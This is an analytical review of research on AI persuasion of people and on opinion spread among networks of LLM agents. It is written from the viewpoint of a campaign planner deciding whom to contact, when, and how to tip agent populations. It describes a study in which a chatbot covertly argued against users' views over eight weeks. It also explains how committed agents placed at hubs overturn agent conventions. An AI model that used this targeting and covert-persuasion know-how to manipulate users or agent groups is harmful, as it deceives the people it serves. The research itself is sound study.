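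*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on people being willing to read a lot.

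Not every format works this well. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found shifts of only 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation clearly beat a single generic message. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Personalised texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral ones, although texts from a small model trained on persuasive arguments did better than texts from the same model without that training.

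A planner can't use any of these numbers directly as the chance that a contact succeeds. An average shift of ten points could mean that one person in ten changed their mind completely, or that everyone moved a little. The comparison with human persuaders comes closer to what a planner needs. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, against 24–34% after talking with a person, but some of them might have changed their answer without any persuasion.

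### Whom it is worth contacting

Whom to contact depends on whether the campaign wants to change minds or prompt action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had an AI try to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 people, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

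Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the United States. Chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among supporters of the opposing candidate. They made people more likely to vote mostly when those people weren't yet certain to vote and the chatbot argued for the candidate they already preferred. A campaign may therefore need one message for opponents and another for supporters who might not vote. A model in which each person is either influenced or not can't represent this difference.

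There was little sign of a backlash. A chatbot that argued for the other candidate didn't significantly change how likely people said they were to vote. But everyone in the experiment had agreed to take part, and people who would refuse such a conversation might react differently to an unwanted message.

Lin and colleagues also estimated how the effect varied with people's characteristics. In Canada, the best predictor was trust in AI, with larger effects on people who trusted it more. In Poland, it was age, with smaller effects on older people. These analyses were exploratory, and the difference between the countries suggests that a rule learned in one campaign may not work in the next.

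Knowing more about each person seems to help less with choosing what to tell them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the AI personal information added only 0.43 points on average, and no method they tried added more than one point.

### Getting people to have the conversation

Most of these studies paid people to talk with a chatbot about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups:

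- In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It did this for eight weeks.
- The single-conversation group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.
- The control group used only the unmodified chatbot and ended with a chat about autumn.

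Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealth persuasion would shift the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The main obstacle was getting the message to people. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The message also had little effect on the people it reached. Those whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views changed no more. The passages that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical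 stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

If only one user in ten agreed to an open conversation, the average shift across all users would be about 0.036 standard deviations, as much as stealth persuasion achieved with everyone. This calculation favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the stealth messages were days or weeks old. Among people with an opening in the last 24 hours of the study, receiving the stealth message had about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers didn't assign people to this subgroup at random, so the figure is only suggestive.

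A failed attempt to persuade someone may make the next attempt harder, so in the model, cᵢ should include this effect even when messages are free. People in the stealth group were more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people who learned of a chatbot's possible bias rated it as less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

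### Influence that fades

The independent cascade assumes that people stay influenced. Follow-up surveys show how far this is from true for conversations with AI.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, opinions | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidate preference | Over a month | About 26%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
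| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions | Five to ten months | About 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, charitable donations | About four and a half months | None detectable |

Lin and colleagues emphasise a higher figure of about a third, which they get by relating each person's later change of opinion to their immediate change. The 26% is more direct evidence because it comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups.

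Fading changes the best time to make contact. In the shelters' model, early seeds are the most valuable because their influence has longer to spread. But suppose an AI campaign persuades ten people before a vote, and only 40% of the effect remains after a month. If it contacts them the day before the vote, all ten still hold the view when they vote, compared with four if it contacts them a month before. The early campaign does better only if those ten people persuade more than six others who still hold the view on the day of the vote.

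### When the network still matters

An AI system can't contact everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms control access through identity checks and may tighten them as AI improves. If the system can't contact 300 of the 1,000 people in the town, those 300 can hear the message only from other people. The system might write to all of the other 700, and it could use a map of friendships to decide which of them to ask to pass the message on.

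The budget can also return because messages attract attention. If a platform blocks any account that sends more than 50 unwanted messages, the planner is limited to 50 such messages per account and must choose the recipients carefully. This limit depends on how people and platforms respond, so a planner might discover it only by exceeding it.

Trust is another reason to go through friends. The people in these experiments were talking with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not beat persuaders whom people already know and trust. Suppose 100 supporters have three undecided friends each, AI persuades 10% of the people it contacts, and a friend persuades 30%. The AI would persuade 30 of the 300 friends by writing to them directly. The supporters would persuade 90 if they all talked to their friends, and 30, as many as the AI, if only a third of them did.

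An AI system may be able to imitate some of this social pressure. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people had a three-way text conversation with one AI agent that tried to persuade them and another that played a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument, and less when it resisted. Influence from apparent peers therefore doesn't have to follow existing friendships, but nobody knows whether an artificial companion could replace the two real friends that some behaviours seem to require.

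No study appears to have measured whether people persuaded by a chatbot pass the view on. The experiments recorded opinions, signatures and donations, but not what participants later told their friends, so the "two others" in the example above is an invented number. The real number could be higher for AI than for human persuaders if people can easily repeat the facts they learned, or lower if they are reluctant to cite a chatbot. Researchers could find out by assigning conversations at random and then surveying the participants' friends. Until then, a planner can estimate the direct effect of an AI campaign much better than its spread.

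### What a POMDP still offers

HEALER learned about friendships from the youths who came to training, but never observed whether the message had spread. When an AI system talks to people itself, any reply it gets is evidence about what that person believes and which arguments might work. A POMDP can describe this situation well. The hidden state is the person's opinion and willingness to listen, the actions are to ask, argue or stop, and the observation is the reply.

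Suppose 60% of people are sympathetic to a cause and 40% are hostile. An appeal raises a sympathetic person's chance of acting by 15 percentage points and lowers a hostile person's by 10. Appealing to everyone gives an average gain of 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 points. The system could instead ask a question first. If the reply indicates the person's true attitude 80% of the time, the system's belief changes as follows:

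- **The reply sounds sympathetic.** The chance that the person is sympathetic rises from 60% to 86%. An appeal would add 11.4 points on average, so the system makes it.
- **The reply sounds hostile.** The chance falls to 27%. An appeal would lower the person's chance of acting by 3.2 points on average, so the system stops.

Since 56% of replies sound sympathetic, asking first raises the average gain to 6.4 points. But some people will lose interest and leave when they get a question. If more than about 22% of the people asked do so, the system does better by appealing straight away. A planner that only tried to maximise the effect of its next message would never ask the question, because the question persuades nobody.

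The system can also apply what it learns from some people to others. If an argument fails with the first 200 people, it will probably fail with the next 200. The system could also ask people whom they would talk to about the subject. This is the nomination question from the village trials, and asking it would take the system almost no effort.

Existing systems do part of this. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. The method could favour a useful question if such questions tended to come before large changes of opinion, but it doesn't plan what to say after each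 possible answer.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, come closer to planning over several rounds. They trained language models by trial and reward to decide what information to reveal, and even a small model became much more persuasive. But another language model played the listener during training. In the human check, 45 people judged whether that listener's changes of opinion were reasonable.

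Neither system chose whom to approach. In the experiments with people, the researchers recruited the participants and assigned them to conversations at random. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with voters by text, but don't describe how either picks its recipients. None of this work documents a system that selects people by the expected effect of contacting them, talks to them, and uses their replies to choose whom to contact next.

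### Personal agents as channels and filters

Since late 2026, more people have had an AI agent that can act between them and whoever sends them a message. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, which keep working when the user isn't chatting with them. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI made Dots available on a cheaper subscription in December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can read users' emails and calendars, and some agents can also report phone notifications, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

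Such an agent could become a new channel for persuasion. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment had to wait for users to raise a suitable topic, but an agent that acts unprompted could start the conversation. A company that controlled the agent's instructions could reach all its users at once, without knowing who their friends are. But the same experiment suggests that users would notice and might leave. The independent cascade model assumes that attempts to persuade people succeed or fail independently, but these attempts would not, because an argument that failed with one user would probably fail with many.

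An agent that sorts its user's messages can also filter them. Suppose a campaign emails 1,000 people and persuades 10% of those who read the message. If everyone reads it, the campaign persuades 100 people. If half of them have agents that discard nine in ten unsolicited appeals, only 550 people read it, and the campaign persuades 55. An agent would probably let through more messages from its user's friends, which would make word of mouth valuable again. If no friend passes the message on, the sender has to get it past the agent, and the spreading models were not designed for that kind of recipient.

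## Do AI agents change their minds as the spreading models say?

When the nodes are AI agents, a planner needs to know how each agent responds to what others write. In the independent cascade model, nodes start out neutral, never change back once influenced, and respond to each neighbour independently. Researchers can test these assumptions more directly on language models than on people, because they can give a model the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it gives each answer.

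### Agents don't start neutral

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* covers 4,400 simulated campaigns on its five small networks. Each campaign lasted ten rounds and concerned one of 55 policy statements, such as a ban on new petrol cars by 2035. All the agents in a campaign used the same model, either GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One persuader argued for the statement in every campaign, and in half of them a rival argued against it.

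After each round, the researchers asked every other agent how far it agreed, on a seven-point scale. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, to get a stance between 0 and 1. "Neutral" counts as 0.5 and "lean to agree" as 0.67, so an agent split evenly between the two has a stance of 0.58.

The researchers also gave each model the statements with no network and no assigned stance, to find its default opinion. The defaults ranged from about 2 to about 6 on the seven-point scale, depending on the topic. A lone persuader generally moved the average stance from the default towards its own position. With a rival present, the average ended close to the default. Even a lone persuader failed on social norms, such as whether children should always defer to their parents. With both GPT models, this was the only topic where the average stance was still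 below neutral at the end.

Density seemed to reduce a lone persuader's influence. In the densest network, 22–52% of agents (depending on the model) moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader, compared with 69–83% in the sparser ones. The pattern reversed when there was a rival, with 49–68% moving towards the first persuader in the densest network and 37–55% in the others. The paper suggests that in a dense network, discussion among peers outweighs a single persuader's messages.

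A simpler explanation is that agents in the densest network had less room to move. The simulator based each agent's starting stance on its closeness to the persuader, and in the densest network almost all agents started in agreement. An agent that starts at 0.9 would have to become completely certain to rise by 0.1. When the persuader had a rival, the starting stances centred on 0.5, which left room to move in both directions.

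The starting stances may also have inflated the movement in the sparser networks. In the lone-persuader runs, the simulator gave some agents a starting stance of 0.1 but told them they had no strong opinion, which would score about 0.5. The paper describes measuring agents' stances before the first round, but it also calls the assigned numbers the round-0 beliefs. If change was measured from the assigned numbers, some agents would appear to have moved before they read anything.

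Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how strongly the default pulls. They simulated discussions among 30 agents built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and scored each post from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They then fitted a formula from research on human opinion:

next opinion = w₁ × current opinion + w₂ × neighbours' average + w₃ × starting opinion + w₄ × default opinion,

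where the weights add up to 1. Classical versions leave out the last term. Including it cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3. It helped Gemma 3 on two topics out of three.

For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the weights were 0.669, 0.004, 0.038 and 0.289, with the last applied to a default opinion of 0.85. The first three sum to 0.711, so if an agent and all its neighbours start at −0.5, the agent's next opinion is −0.5 × 0.711 + 0.289 × 0.85 = −0.11. The agent loses most of its opposition in one step, even though all its neighbours were equally opposed.

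The weights also show how much neighbours can change an agent's opinion. If all of an agent's neighbours switched permanently from −1 to 1, its opinion would eventually rise by 2 × w₂ / (1 − w₁). For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the rise is about 0.02 on a scale two points wide, so a planner could do almost nothing to change the agent's opinion through its neighbours. For Gemma 3 on the same topic, the rise is nearly 1.

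These figures need some caution because a formula that ignored neighbours often predicted opinions about as well as one that included them. The default term may also reflect other effects, including errors in the software that scored the posts. If that software rates neutral posts as mildly favourable, the formula will treat the error as a pull towards mildly favourable opinions. The prompts also repeated each agent's assigned stance, which may have changed the weights.

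Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, separated agents' default opinions from their tendency to agree with any statement. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds, and asked for opinions on each statement and its opposite. An agent that agrees both that pizza is better than sushi and that it isn't has a bias towards agreement. This bias was about as strong as the effect of the other agent's arguments in Llama, but close to zero in GPT-4o and Grok.

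For most of the six models, the default opinion had the largest effect and the other agent's arguments came second. In GPT-4o and Grok, the arguments tended to have the larger effect, although these two models changed their opinions least. Opinions usually settled after one or two exchanges. The shelters' model, in which every attempt has the same chance of success, would therefore overstate the value of repeating a message to such agents.

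The differences between models matter because the evidence comes from ageing models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer training methods may make models give more weight to the current conversation, but they note that three models can't establish this. A planner would have to measure the default opinion again for each new model. To estimate the effect of its own messages, it would also have to subtract the drift towards that default that happens without any campaign.

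### Influenced agents can change back

Agents' stances often reversed direction when a persuader had a rival. In *Belief Cascades*, 58% of GPT-4o agents and 70% of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents started near neutral and then changed direction at least twice in ten rounds. For GPT-4o, this was about three times the share with a lone persuader, partly because more agents started near neutral when there was a rival. Even four alternating moves of 0.03 would meet this definition, so the figures don't show that most agents repeatedly switched sides.

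Agreement across a whole group can be much more stable. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. They told each agent how many of its peers accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then asked it to adopt or decline it. Agents that already believed the claim could keep or abandon it.

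In a network of 30 agents, the researchers gradually increased the share of permanent believers until the claim took over, then gradually removed them. The rest of the group went on believing the claim. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a claim and the pressure needed to sustain it was larger for less plausible claims. Results with Mistral 7B were similar.

The cascade's assumption that influence is permanent may therefore work for a group that has reached agreement, even though any member could leave. The assumption is less safe for a few converts among agents who disagree. In this experiment, the peers who hadn't accepted the claim were only undecided, and nobody argued against it.

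### Neighbours don't act independently

Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested the spreading rule itself in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told Mistral 7B, a small model released in 2023, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated each combination 200 times for four posts.

When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If each contact had an independent effect, 20 sharing contacts would lead the agent to share it at most about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But when 20 of 100 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

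A rule based on the fraction of contacts who have shared fails too, because agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, or roughly a third. An agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18, or roughly a tenth. The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the agent shared a post supporting gun ownership 82% of the time, but shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

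The cascades were still predictable. Baumann and Starnini ran them on networks of 1,000 agents, then replaced each agent with a random draw using the measured probabilities. The two sets of results matched closely, including the share of seeds needed for a post to spread widely. This is to be expected because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. But when they used an average response that ignored each agent's number of contacts, the predicted reach on networks with large hubs was wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

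Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that agents needed reinforcement. The chance of adopting a claim followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few endorsements and then rising steeply. Agents had a 50% chance of adopting a plausible claim when three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones endorsed it. Instructions had an even larger effect. Agents described as credulous adopted a claim after one endorsement, while those described as highly sceptical never did.

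As with complex contagion among people, the claims spread further where connected agents had neighbours in common, reaching 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones with the same number of ties. Seeds placed far apart could therefore fail among such agents, as they did on the ring. The exact figures are doubtful because the simulation always described an agent's neighbours as a group of ten. An agent with two believers among four neighbours read that five of ten peers believed, and Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that two of four and five of ten produce different responses.

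### Relayed messages usually carry less weight

In the cascade model, a newly influenced node passes the message along a tie as effectively as a seed would. *Belief Cascades* tested this by counting how often each agent saw a persuader's own posts and how often it saw the persuader's message through another agent on the same side. The table shows the average change in stance per exposure in the runs with two rivals. Positive numbers are movements towards the statement.

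| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader in favour, direct | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Persuader in favour, relayed | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Persuader against, direct | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Persuader against, relayed | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

Over a whole run, direct exposure shifted agents by a total of 0.16–0.26 towards the persuader in favour and 0.22–0.32 towards the persuader against. Relayed messages in favour had almost no effect. Relayed messages against had between a tenth and two-fifths of the direct effect on three models, and were as strong as direct exposure on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

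The study did not assign exposures at random, so an agent that was already changing its stance might have followed or commented on different accounts and therefore seen different posts. The direct effects held up after adjustment for the agent, the round, the network, the topic and the previous stance. The relayed effects were less stable, and those against the statement lost statistical significance under one set of adjustments.

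When there was only one persuader, most agents in the sparser networks moved towards its position, but the number of exposures barely predicted opinion change. Perhaps the first few messages caused most of the change, as in Brockers and colleagues' conversations. If so, a model that gives each new exposure a fresh chance of success would be wrong even when there is no rival persuader.

### Why ten copies are not ten listeners

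The agents in a network may all be copies of one model. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) asked networks of 48 agents whether statements about medicines were correct. When every agent used the same Llama 3.1 model and had the same role, they all started with the same answer and their beliefs barely changed.

Giving the agents different roles, such as physician or mathematician, added little variety. Their beliefs changed more but often changed back, and in 65% of the runs all the agents still agreed at the start. Mixing in 14 versions of Llama 3 with different specialist training had a larger effect. With this mix, about 70% of the agents on average started with the most common answer.

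Shared responses change what a planner should expect. Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of convincing each of ten agents. The table compares independent agents, copies of one model that always respond identically, and copies whose responses are partly random. In the last case, the argument has a 25% chance of suiting the model. If it does, it has a 90% chance of convincing each copy, and otherwise it has a 10% chance.

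| Ten listeners | Average number convinced | Chance that none is convinced | Chance that at least eight are convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 3 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Partly random copies | 3 | 26% | 23% |
| Identical copies | 3 | 70% | 30% |

The average is the same in each case until the message spreads beyond the ten agents. Suppose all ten are connected to an eleventh agent, which accepts the message from any of them. It hears the message 97% of the time if the ten are independent and 30% of the time if they are identical. Counting the eleventh agent, the average total is therefore 3.97 agents when the ten are independent and 3.3 when they are identical.

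Copies also make early results more informative. When agents are independent, convincing the first doesn't change the chance of convincing the second. Among the partly random copies, one success raises the chance of convincing the next from 30% to 70%, and one failure lowers it to 13%. A planner should therefore test an argument on one copy before using it on the rest. A planner with access to the same model can run this test without contacting anyone in the network.

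But the rise from 30% to 70% means a contact can become more valuable after an earlier one. This violates adaptive submodularity even if the planner sees every result, so the 63% guarantee for adaptive greedy selection no longer applies.

### Does a stated stance count as a belief?

All these experiments measured what agents wrote, chose or were likely to answer. Savcisens and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can't separate a real change of belief from conformity. In *Belief Cascades*, the simulator also wrote each agent's current stance into the agent's instructions, so a stance could last partly because the software kept repeating it.

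One way to look for a deeper change is to test whether persuasion affects later, unrelated work. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) gave agents built mainly on GPT-4.1 nano a persuasive argument on a controversial topic, then asked them to write code or research a different subject online. For comparison, some agents had a neutral conversation with the same structure before the task, and others had no conversation.

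| Before the task | Web research time | Websites visited | Coding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 83 seconds | 2.5 | 21 seconds |
| Neutral conversation | 61 seconds | 2.1 | 51 seconds |
| Persuasive conversation | 96 seconds | 2.4 | 25 seconds |

Web research took 56% longer after persuasion than after the neutral conversation, but only 15% longer than after no conversation. In most respects, the neutral conversation was the condition that differed most from the other two. Web activity also rose whether or not the agent had changed its stated stance, and the kinds of agent that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change their behaviour more. Earlier conversation can therefore affect later work, but these results are weak evidence that a new belief caused the difference.

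In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues wrote a stance into the prompt just before the task. Agents described as believing a claim averaged 3.2 web searches, while those described as disbelieving it averaged 4.4. Stating a belief in the prompt can therefore change an agent's behaviour without any persuasion.

Agents can also change their stated stances without much persuasion. When Jeong and colleagues used no persuasive tactic, Llama 3.1 agents changed their stance and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions in 87% of trials. Every persuasive tactic they tried produced fewer lasting changes. A planner that counted every changed answer as a success would credit its arguments with changes that would have happened without them.

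The opposite error, missing a real change, is also possible because agents rarely announce one. In *Belief Cascades*, only 0.18% of the persuaded agents' messages stated a reversal, and 12.4% softened an earlier position. The researchers detected the other shifts from the probabilities behind the answers, which an outside planner may not be able to see. A planner with only the agents' replies would have much weaker observations than a POMDP needs to track who has changed.

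If the planner's goal is to change the answers agents give, it matters less whether their beliefs change too. For example, when a team of agents votes on whether to accept a code change, a changed vote counts even if the agent was only conforming. But if the planner wants agents to act differently next week, it has to measure what they do then.

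## Among AI agents, does it matter whom you reach and when?

Groups of AI agents often settle on a shared convention, such as a file format or a name for something. In simulations, the number of agents a planner must influence to replace that convention depends heavily on where they sit in the network. The best time to campaign is less clear because it depends on what a rival does.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

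Committed agents promote one alternative and never switch. The critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to overturn what a population has settled on. It was about 25% in experiments with human groups. In earlier simulations with AI agents, it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, but any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first study to measure it on networks.

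The agents played the naming game. In each turn, two connected agents each say one of two words, such as "she" or "he". They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers what it and its partner said in its last five conversations. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole population, but one word usually takes over.

Querying a live model for every word would cost too much with 10,000 agents, so Passaro and colleagues used tables from an earlier study. That study had given each model all 1,365 possible memories and recorded how likely it was to produce each word. A simulated agent looks up its own memory in the table and draws a word at random with those probabilities. The tables covered Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with 11 pairs of words.

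Each test started with a population that agreed on one word. The researchers replaced some of the agents with committed ones and looked for the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs. They used two main networks, in which every agent had at least four ties. In the uneven network, agents had 8.6 ties on average and hubs had up to 100. In the near-even network, the average was 4.8 and most agents had four or five. The table shows the critical mass across all models and word pairs.

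| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network, median (mean) | Near-even network, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most ties | 2.6% (9.0%) | 6.4% (14.5%) |
| Random agents | 16.0% (21.1%) | 12.8% (19.0%) |
| Agents with the fewest ties | 34.9% (36.6%) | 15.4% (21.3%) |

On the uneven network, the median attack therefore takes about 260 hubs or 1,600 random agents, a sixfold difference. The difference in means is smaller, with random placement taking just over twice as many agents as hubs, because some conventions are hard to overturn wherever the agents are placed. Hubs never needed a larger critical mass than random agents in any combination of model, word pair and network.

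### Why placement matters more than in a simple cascade

In a simple cascade, choosing a few more seeds at random works almost as well as choosing them carefully, because a single contact is enough to influence someone and people stay influenced. A single contact may not be enough to change an established convention among AI agents, because an agent might encounter the new word once but keeps encountering the old one from all the other agents.

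Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever word it heard more often in its last five conversations, and any agent can meet any other. If 10% of agents are committed to the new word, the share using it settles at about 11%. If 16% are committed, it settles at about 23%. If 17% are committed, it grows until everyone uses the new word. The last few committed agents add far more to the new word's share than the earlier ones, so returns don't diminish and the 63% guarantee for greedy selection no longer applies.

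The threshold in this example is close to the 16% in the table partly by luck, since the four models follow more complicated rules and differ widely from one another.

Hubs help because they talk more. The simulation picks a random tie for each conversation, so an agent with ten times as many ties has ten times as many conversations. By a rough calculation from the published numbers of ties, the best-connected 2.6% of agents on the uneven network fill about 16% of the places in conversations. A random 16% of agents also fill 16%, and the least-connected 35% fill about 17%. On the near-even network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. Placement therefore changes how many agents the planner needs, but it hardly seems to change the share of places they need to fill.

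A platform could therefore reduce the hubs' advantage by limiting how often each agent can speak. If every agent started the same number of conversations, the hubs would fill only about 9% of the places. Passaro and colleagues tested this rule's effect on how fast populations reach agreement, but not its effect on the critical mass.

The result also applies only to hubs that the planner controls. In each round of the simulation, a hub with 55 ties has about 13 conversations and an agent with four ties has about one. Agents remember only their last five conversations, so the hub replaces its whole memory in less than half a round, while the other agent takes more than five rounds. If a planner only persuaded a hub to try the new word, the hub's neighbours would soon bring it back to the old one.

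### Exceptions by model

The medians combine results from four models that behave very differently. Each model's agents tend to choose one word of a pair over the other when they start with empty memories, and that word is usually harder to overturn. The table shows the median critical mass for random placement on the uneven network.

| Model | Overturning the preferred word | Overturning the other word |
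|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 37.1% | 14.1% |
| Phi-4 | 21.1% | 18.6% |

With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn agreement on the less preferred word in six word pairs. In two other pairs, agreement on one of the words collapsed without any committed agents. A model's default opinion can therefore matter more than where committed agents are placed.

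Whether a sparse network makes a population easier to tip also depends on the model. When each agent has only four ties, overturning Phi-4's preferred word takes a median of 13% of agents, compared with 29% when all agents can meet. For Llama, it takes more agents on the sparse network (31%) than when all can meet (24%). For most of the models, a test in which all agents can meet would make a convention look more stable than it is on a sparse network.

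All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the task is much simpler than most of what agents do. The agents choose between only two words, there is no correct answer, and they can't give reasons. A team of agents deciding whether a piece of code is safe can run it, which might make it harder for a few stubborn members to win over the rest.

The arrangement of links may also matter less in other tasks. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) connected ten copies of a small model with 40 one-way links, each letting one copy see another's past choices. Rearranging the links barely changed the group's score in games where agents gain by agreeing or by sharing discoveries, but it did matter in games where agents could free-ride or crowd one another out. The study is a weak test of whether hubs matter in an attack, because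 it had only ten agents and no committed minority.

### Stronger models and extra voices

The agents in a real network may run on different models, and some influence the group more than others. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models from the same family in groups of 24 agents. They gave each model its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and filled its agents' memories with that label at the start. In all seven families tested, the group most often ended up with the strongest model's label. In groups with two models, the stronger model's label won 67–83% of the time. But when three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, not far from the 33% expected by chance.

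Minegishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models more consistently repeat the most common label in their memory. A committed agent is the extreme case, because it repeats its own label whatever it hears. So the agents most worth winning over may also be the hardest to persuade. In the two-model groups, the stronger model's agents moved much less towards the other label than the weaker model's did. Every agent could meet every other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak model at a hub would have more influence than a strong one with few connections.

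Adding accounts may not help if they don't reach more agents. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, had 12 agents discuss rules for online platforms over six rounds. In each round after the first, every agent saw four posts from its peers and one from an attacker. The attacker used either one account or four in rotation, and the total number of views was the same in both cases.

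With the four main models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further on a seven-point scale than one account did. With three larger models, four accounts moved it 0.040 points less than one. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results fit the calculation for the naming game, where the share of conversations mattered more than the number of committed agents. But they do not test reinforcement, because no agent saw two of the attacker's accounts agree in the same round.

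### What real agent networks look like

A planner has to find a network's hubs before using them. The best-studied public network of AI agents is Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit that launched in January 2026. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 15,083 accounts in Moltbook's first 12 days, counting a tie whenever one agent commented on another's post.

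Only about 1% of these ties ran in both directions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports about 20%, probably because it defines a tie differently. In the naming game, both agents learn from every conversation, but on Moltbook an author may never read or answer the comments, so influence may run only one way.

The site also has two kinds of hub, accounts that comment on many others' posts and accounts that receive comments from many others. One account commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no account received comments from more than 423. The most popular authors probably had more commenters than this, because the site's software returned at most 100 comments per post. The 20 leading commenters and the 20 leading recipients of comments had no account in common. A planner can turn its own agent into the first kind of hub by having it comment a lot, which is easier than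 making it an author who attracts comments, but nobody knows how many agents would take notice.

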